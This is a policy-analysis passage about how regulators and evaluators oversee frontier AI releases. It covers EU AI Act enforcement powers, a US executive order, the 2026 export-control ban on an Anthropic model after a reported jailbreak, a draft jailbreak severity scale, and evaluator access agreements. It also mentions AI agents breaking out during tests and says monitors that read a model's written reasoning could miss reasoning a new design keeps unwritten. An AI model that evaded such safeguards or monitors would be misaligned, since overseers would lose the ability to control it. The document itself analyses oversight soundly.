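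Developers have clearer protection against fines. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The regulation describes no such exchange of findings and replies before an interim order. Larch could still go to court, since *Recital 169*, law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the Act's preamble, confirms that the Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. But a decision stays in force during a challenge unless the EU judges suspend it. If Larch's model has only four months of sales left, winning the case a year later would be too late to save them.

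The regulation also entitles the Commission to the kind of access that METR has only with Anthropic's consent. The Commission can require access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the Commission's evaluators do.

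The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. METR and Apollo Research, which signed agreements with OpenAI in November, would have to account for those ties. The rule makes sense, but it could exclude some of the people who know the models best.

### What the Commission has done so far

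In May, the Commission had no way to compel access to a model. It had met Anthropic several times about Mythos but had not been given access to the model, whose release the company had restricted because of its hacking abilities. A spokesperson quoted in Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

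The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and the requests to them concerned transparency and copyright. A separate set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of that set, though they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

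In October the Commission turned to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

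Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By the spokesperson's account, the Commission had not gone beyond the first step in the table with either company.

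The proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts some research activity, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exemption covers testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires makers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use.

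If the exemption covers testing, the Commission could keep a model off the European market but could do little about it during development. The break-ins happened during tests, so a power over sales alone would not have prevented them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after weeks of conflict within the White House. A draft he abandoned in May had proposed 90 days of testing, which The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* described as mandatory. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access.

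The arrangement applies to *covered frontier models*. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of the models' cyber capabilities. A model with dangerous biology capabilities but weak hacking skills would apparently fall outside the order.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be some time before the public gets it. The developer and the government together choose the partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their software before criminals can use the model against them. The 30 days may not delay the launch if Larch hands over its model while its engineers are still finishing it, but they could delay it by a month if the government wants the finished version.

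The order gives officials no power to stop a release. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a developer can decline to take part. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, which matters mainly if officials go beyond the order. If an official asks Larch to wait sixty days, for example, Larch cannot sue on the ground that the order mentions only thirty.

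*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, identified several ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might stay out, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risk. The order left officials to write that definition by the start of August.

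Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The charge of de facto licensing

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had already made a stronger accusation. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank, he argues that the administration now decides what standards the most capable models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but thinks the steps together do.

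The administration's formal position is the disclaimer in the order, which rules out less than it seems to because it applies only to the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves every power that government departments already have by law, including export controls. The Commerce Department could therefore act against Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order without contradicting its text. The White House can truthfully deny that the order created a licence, even if Conner is right about how developers now behave.

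His best evidence of that behaviour is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to launch the model openly in June, but at the government's request it limited access to a small group of partners until the administration gave what Axios called a green light in July. This was de facto licensing, but of a single release, and it came two weeks after the government had acted against a rival's models. It does not show that other developers will wait, or that OpenAI would do so again once the shock of that action had passed.

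Conner also worries about favouritism. Under secret rules, he writes, officials could let the Republican National Committee have a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. His example is hypothetical, and he gives no evidence that anything like it has happened. But secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect, and a developer that wants its own model approved has a reason to keep quiet about it.

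He objects mostly to the White House's procedure, not to blocking power as such, which leaves more room for agreement than the word "licensing" suggests. He allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider letting the executive restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

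### Bills in Congress and the law in New York

Conner described two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address these problems. Congress had passed neither bill when Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

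*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would override state AI laws only where they were less strict, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. None of these changes would let an official stop a release. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original bill with her, had not agreed to them, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

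Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called on Congress to give the government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks.

Democrats would need Republican votes to create such a power. They will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats. A federal blocking power before 2029 therefore depends on Trump signing the bill or many Republicans voting to override his veto.

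New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed this ban. The amended act instead requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Larch would have to tell the state how it manages risk, but it would not need the state's permission to release a model.

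### Registration in China

China routinely checks many AI services before launch. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. Companies generally wait for registration before opening a chatbot to the public, so the regulator can delay a launch by leaving an application undecided.

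Much of the assessment concerns what the service might tell its users, including about politics. The rules also don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. So a Chinese developer could run a test like OpenAI's without registering the model first, although other Chinese laws might apply if the model broke into someone's computers.

### How durable the powers are

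A president can cancel an executive order with another one. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which contained some similar tasks, lasted until Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The early-access arrangement could end as quickly, which gives developers less reason to earn officials' goodwill.

The American government's testing centre is in an even weaker position. It belongs to the Commerce Department's standards institute, which the order's lead departments only have to consult. The NSA decides which models the arrangement covers. Older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service noted that they did not provide for public transparency or include every leading developer. The order brought no new money for the institute's tasks, and the plan to move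 three of the centre's senior officials closer to the White House would leave the centre with less experience. The centre could still influence a release through those officials, but that influence would depend on their personal access to the White House.

The British institute also depends on decisions in Washington. It tests American models by agreement with their developers. If the unpublished framework turned out to forbid sharing these models with foreign governments, the institute would lose early access and might not be allowed to read the rule.

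The EU's powers are harder to remove because they are in legislation, which the Commission cannot repeal by itself. Legislators can still weaken them. In 2026, at the Commission's suggestion, they postponed other parts of the AI Act to December 2027 and August 2028, but they let the powers over the most advanced models begin on time. The AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, though they would have to watch companies from Europe, America and China.

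The Commission can also impose a fine up to five years after the conduct in question, and each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the October requests concern a breach of the Act, OpenAI and Anthropic could face a fine as late as October 2031, after they have released many more models. A developer that expects to deal with the same regulator for that long has good reason to answer its questions honestly.

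American pressure is the main threat to these powers. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further. The Commission might then keep its legal powers but hesitate to use them.

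## The June 2026 ban on Claude Fable 5 and how it was settled

On 12 June 2026, before the European Commission's enforcement powers had begun, the US Commerce Department used an older kind of law, export controls, to restrict two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed Fable's safeguards and promised officials more access to future models.

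### From release to shutdown

Since April, Anthropic had given its Mythos models only to selected organisations, so they could fix their own software before hackers had similar tools. US officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One addition was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, but the episode damaged trust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

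On 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Because the two products shared a model, a *jailbreak* of Fable 5 (a way of prompting it that gets past its safeguards) might give a member of the public some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

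Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak within days and reported it to the company. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said that the hacking skills of every leading developer's models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

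Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without describing it. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks later wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. The accounts differ on how willing Amodei was to talk, but in all of them Anthropic left Fable on the market after officials asked it to take the model down.

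At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use one. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the requirement covered a French student in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and a violation could bring criminal penalties, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown.

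The export rule had the effect of a product recall, and lawyers doubted that this was legal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems. Earlier rulings that protect published computer code as speech might also have helped Anthropic. No court appears to have tested these arguments. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, which was probably faster than suing.

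### What the bypass showed

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain why the restrictions had become necessary that Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Officials speaking anonymously said the NSA had reviewed the reported weaknesses and believed that someone could strip away Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but found no evidence for it. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

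Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed almost nothing. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

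Many security experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that over 40 people had signed by Sunday and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported, and said the jailbreak had only unlocked a routine kind of code review. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, and many signatories use AI models in their work, so they had something to lose from the ban. They also knew much more than most officials about what an attacker could do with the results.

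The comparison with weaker models shows that people could do little harm with what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. The NSA seems to have worried more about what a patient foreign intelligence service might get out of the same model with other methods, which the comparison does not show. There was some evidence for that worry. On the day of the release Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Davies as saying that the team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps. Anthropic's claim that no tester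 had found a universal jailbreak was compatible with Davies's account, but it made the safeguards sound more secure.

However, researchers at the American testing centre, then still called CAISI, tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If Anthropic has reported their view fairly, the government had banned a model whose safeguards its own testers thought were very strong.

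Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the ban. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases by the leading companies if officials treated every developer alike. No developer knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, and the British institute had reported in December 2025 that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. An administration official partly answered the objection by telling Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set, but that any model that reached that level would have to go through the administration.

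### What each side gave and kept

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Some officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic could not have supplied. The government gave way in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back. Commerce dropped the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

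Mythos, the more dangerous model, came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, because Anthropic knew every organisation that had Mythos but could not know everyone who had Fable.

| Term | Who gave it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier against the reported jailbreak | Anthropic | The product |
| More false alarms on harmless requests | Anthropic | The product |
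| Mythos 5 returns first to approved American organisations | Anthropic | The release (who gets the model) |
| Early government access to major new models and their safeguards | Anthropic | Procedure, though it could delay a release |
| Quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and early sight of threat reports | Anthropic | Procedure |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic | Resources |
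| Work towards a voluntary standard for the industry | Anthropic | Procedure |
| An end to the licence requirement | The government | The release |

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and a different jailbreak could still work. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the blocked requests in Fable's place.

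Anthropic had already made this *safety margin*, the band of probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Enlarging it further meant deciding how much risk to accept and how much usefulness to give up. That made it a core decision, though a small one, and Anthropic made it under an order that kept the model off the market.

The four commitments, listed in Anthropic's last four rows of the table, affect fewer of the core decisions. Anthropic will give government testers early access to models that "materially advance" what AI can do in areas relevant to national security, but it did not promise a fixed testing period or agree to wait for the testers' approval. It will also share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently, and lend the government some of the computing power for the tests. The testing centre needs the help,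 as it had a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

Anthropic also kept the right to disagree. In its post announcing the settlement, it repeated that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special and had involved only routine defensive work. It would probably have dropped the point if it had given in completely.

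The published terms commit the government to very little. They do not require it to meet a standard of evidence before issuing another order, give advance notice, finish its reviews by a deadline or treat Anthropic's rivals the same way. Lutnick withdrew the restriction on two models but kept whatever legal power he had used to impose it. On the night of the ban, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. It repeated the request on 30 June, but the settlement did not include such a process.

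### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. A source told Axios that such a measure might have averted the export controls. Anthropic has since drafted one and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. In a post on the draft, Anthropic sets out four criteria.

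| Criterion | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts could work much faster |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
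| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist work | The technique is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The assessor can later raise the level, for example because nobody can fix the fault soon, but cannot lower it.

Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a new capability. Finding it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

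Applying the scale to Amazon's report would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. If weaker models could do everything that Fable did, the capability gain was zero and the other three criteria would not have mattered. The scale measures what a jailbreak has unlocked so far. It gives little weight to what the jailbreak suggests about the rest of the safeguards, which was apparently the NSA's concern. Under the draft, an official could ask for a higher level by arguing that the score understated the real risk, but the two sides would then be arguing about judgement again.

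The baseline could also cause problems. When rival developers release stronger models, the same jailbreak scores lower, even if it helps an attacker as much as before. This makes sense for a single finding, because blocking one model does little good when attackers can get the same help from others. But across the industry, each developer's release would make the next developer's jailbreaks look less severe.

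Still, a shared scale would be useful even if its designers have an interest in the result. If it had existed in June, the government would have had to say which score it disputed, and Anthropic could have answered something more precise than a telephone warning. But a scale cannot by itself stop officials from acting on a finding rated harmless.

### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted partners. The government reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 8 July. After OpenAI announced that release, Altman told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process" and that both sides would learn how to do it better next time.

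The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, which was formally correct. Lutnick had described Fable's return differently, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, according to The Tribune's *US lifts export controls on Anthropics Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had legally needed permission, but both companies waited until the government was satisfied.

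OpenAI had good commercial reasons to wait. A developer that delays a launch by 12 days loses some sales and perhaps a little of its lead. A recall after launch interrupts customers who have already built the model into their work, and gives everyone else reason to fear that the product may be withdrawn again. The Fable ban made a recall believable, so a developer that wanted to avoid one would accept a delay even if it thought the government's worries were exaggerated.

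For the same reason, Altman's praise is weak evidence that the process was fair. He will need the same officials' goodwill for his next model, and he had just watched them take a rival's product off the market. He may well have meant what he said, since OpenAI got its release in under two weeks without a public quarrel, a much better result than Anthropic's. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told Axios that there was "far too much confusion" about how the White House vetted models.

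### The Pentagon dispute and the charge of retaliation

Many people suspected that the government had banned Fable to punish Anthropic for an earlier quarrel. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and asked that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. No American business had received it before. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Hegseth relied on two statutes, and that Anthropic filed a lawsuit over each.

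Anthropic won the first case. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked one designation in March and struck it down permanently on 27 August. The statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

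Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

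Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court ruled on the export controls, which came from Commerce. Its stated concern was that users could get Fable to answer requests it should refuse, whereas the Pentagon had complained that Claude refused too much. Lin did find that one part of this administration was willing to punish Anthropic for its views, which makes the suspicion about June more reasonable.

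Some of what officials said in June also supports the suspicion, because it has no bearing on whether a model is safe. They complained to reporters about Anthropic's manner as much as about its model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be the answer, after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". Officials also resented the company's use of a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat".

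The sequence of events fits retaliation less well. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Anthropic's relations with the White House had been improving since April, and the White House denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation in November. The government also asked OpenAI, which had not fought with the Pentagon, to hold back its next model.

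Retaliation alone therefore does not explain the ban well. More likely, the earlier quarrels made officials quicker to assume the worst of Anthropic, so they gave it 90 minutes when they might have given a company they trusted a week. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell whether this happened.

The appeals court's ruling concerned procurement, but it could affect later disputes over releases. If it stands, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has to consider that officials who dislike the limits it builds into a model can punish it without blocking the release.

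### A settlement or compliance under threat

Anthropic was in a bad position to hold out. It had filed on 1 June for a public share offering, and investors would want to know whether the government might switch off its best model again. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May, or about $129 million a day, though nobody outside the company knows how much of that depended on Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

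The government also had reasons to settle. It was trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that removing the best models from all foreign use so abruptly made that programme pointless (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Politicians in France and Britain treated the ban as proof that their countries relied too heavily on American companies. While it lasted, the ban also deprived American security teams of a tool that many of them wanted.

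Both sides had something to lose from a longer dispute, and both made concessions. Most of Anthropic's four commitments extended nearly two years of work with government testers, and Fable returned to general release, so Anthropic did not simply surrender. But only Anthropic accepted limits on what it would do next time, so the arrangement depends heavily on the government's restraint.

Each side could also claim that the other had cheated first. Anthropic said it had told officials about the release in advance and received their approval, but officials banned the model three days after it came out. Officials thought that Anthropic had taken liberties with the list of Mythos users and then dismissed a serious warning. In a repeated game, such grievances start a cycle of retaliation. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the ban might make developers less open with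 the government about their models, according to Nolan.

A run of releases without another ban would not show which kind of arrangement this is, because developers will cooperate whether they fear the government or trust it. OpenAI's case doesn't show this either, because OpenAI did what officials asked. A better test would be a developer declining a request and keeping its model on sale while the two sides examined the evidence. Anthropic tried this on 12 June and received Lutnick's letter the same day.

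## Which decisions developers keep and which procedures they concede

A developer bargaining with METR or Apollo Research can choose what to give up, because it is under much less pressure than Anthropic was in June. No private evaluator can send a letter like Lutnick's. In their October and November 2026 agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI conceded a good deal of access and some control over methods, but kept the decisions on training, acceptable risk and release. American courts drew a similar line between employers and unions decades ago, and the courts' reasoning helps explain why companies negotiate over some decisions and refuse to negotiate over others.

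### The line in American labour law

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain with its workers' union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The employer must bargain in good faith but does not have to agree. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually put its final offer into effect. The Act does not specify whether hiring a contractor or closing part of a business counts as a condition of employment, so the courts had to decide.

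In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained with the union before replacing unionised maintenance workers at a California plant with a contractor's employees. The contractor's employees did the same work in the same plant, and the company had neither invested capital nor changed its line of business. It wanted to lower its labour costs, which the union could have helped it do through bargaining.

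Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its scope. In his view, employers need not bargain over decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as where to invest or whether to stay in a line of business, even when people lose their jobs as a result. He also excluded product design and methods of sale from compulsory bargaining.

The full Court adopted much of this reasoning in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over the fee, and dismissed about 35 workers. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract, but did have to bargain over the effects on the workers, such as severance pay, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time".

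The majority weighed what bargaining might achieve against the burden on the business. The union had no control over the nursing home's fee, so it could offer little to solve the problem. The company might need to act quickly or in secret, and a union could use the talks to delay a closure it had no right to prevent.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that this test weighed the burden on management but left out the workers' interest in keeping their jobs. He also thought the majority was guessing that talks would seldom help, since unions sometimes make concessions that keep a business open. James Atleson, a labour-law scholar, went further in *Values and Assumptions in American Labor Law* (1983), arguing that judges had taken such limits from their own beliefs about managers' rights and not from the statute.

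Another practical criticism is that bargaining over effects often starts after the main decision is final, when the union has little left to trade. If an employer skips these talks, the labour board's usual remedy can be as small as two weeks' pay for each worker.

The distinction between decisions and their effects applies fairly easily to AI. Release is the core decision, while access, notice and testing time resemble the effects. Larch wants to decide alone for the same reasons as the cleaning company. It may have to respond to a rival within days, and it does not want its plans to leak. An evaluator can't change the rival's launch date either.

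However, the Court's reasoning favours the evaluator when the dispute is about danger. Larch's decision to release a model depends partly on whether the model is safe, and the evaluator may know more about that than Larch's managers do. The union in the cleaning case could not change the fee, but an evaluator can supply the fact that a release should depend on. Stewart kept investment decisions out of bargaining because they are not mainly about working conditions, whereas a decision to release a model with a known fault is largely about the risk that the evaluator was invited to study.

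Unions also have legal rights that evaluators lack. Workers choose their union, the law obliges the employer to deal with it, and its members can strike. Larch chooses its own evaluator and owes it only what their contract provides. Severance pay can make up for some of the harm of a closure, but nobody could negotiate over the effects of a catastrophic release after it happened. The labour cases explain why developers want the current division between the decisions they keep and the procedures they concede, and show that such a division can last for decades, but they are a poor argument that it is the right one for AI.

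### What Anthropic opened to METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Reuters reported that six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share almost all information with them, according to Punto Informatico. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

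Customer data, legally privileged material and *model architecture*, the internal design of a model, remain off limits. An evaluator can do most of its work without the first two. Architecture is a valuable trade secret, but it can also affect safety. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. If a new design let the model do more of that reasoning without writing it down, the monitor would catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might not realise why. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, describes circumstances in which Anthropic may share architecture, as well as a barrier between the six evaluators and their colleagues at METR. Anthropic has reason to want that barrier, since METR also works with OpenAI.

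Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that. Because Anthropic decides which evaluators move up, it can use this repeated game to reward evaluators it likes, just as evaluators can reward developers for being open.

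The arrangement produced a substantial report within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that outsiders could hardly have studied from a finished model. Anthropic had most of the best evidence removed before publication. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic, who had seen that evidence, were very unsure how to interpret much of it. Better access therefore does not end the argument over how much risk is too much, and Anthropic still makes that decision.

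The team's size limits what it can cover. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to receive as much material as employees do and to spend most of their time trying to keep up with it while also designing their own tests. He would still rather have the arrangement than not. Krell is probably right about a complete audit, but METR can study a few important questions well. How much this achieves depends on whether METR or Anthropic chooses the questions.

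### What OpenAI opened to its four assessors

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. It describes this as open-ended work in which the testers apply their own methods. For GPT-5, they studied subjects including deception, offensive hacking and planning for biology lab work. Evaluators therefore had some freedom of method before 2026, but they mostly could not see how OpenAI trained its models or used them internally.

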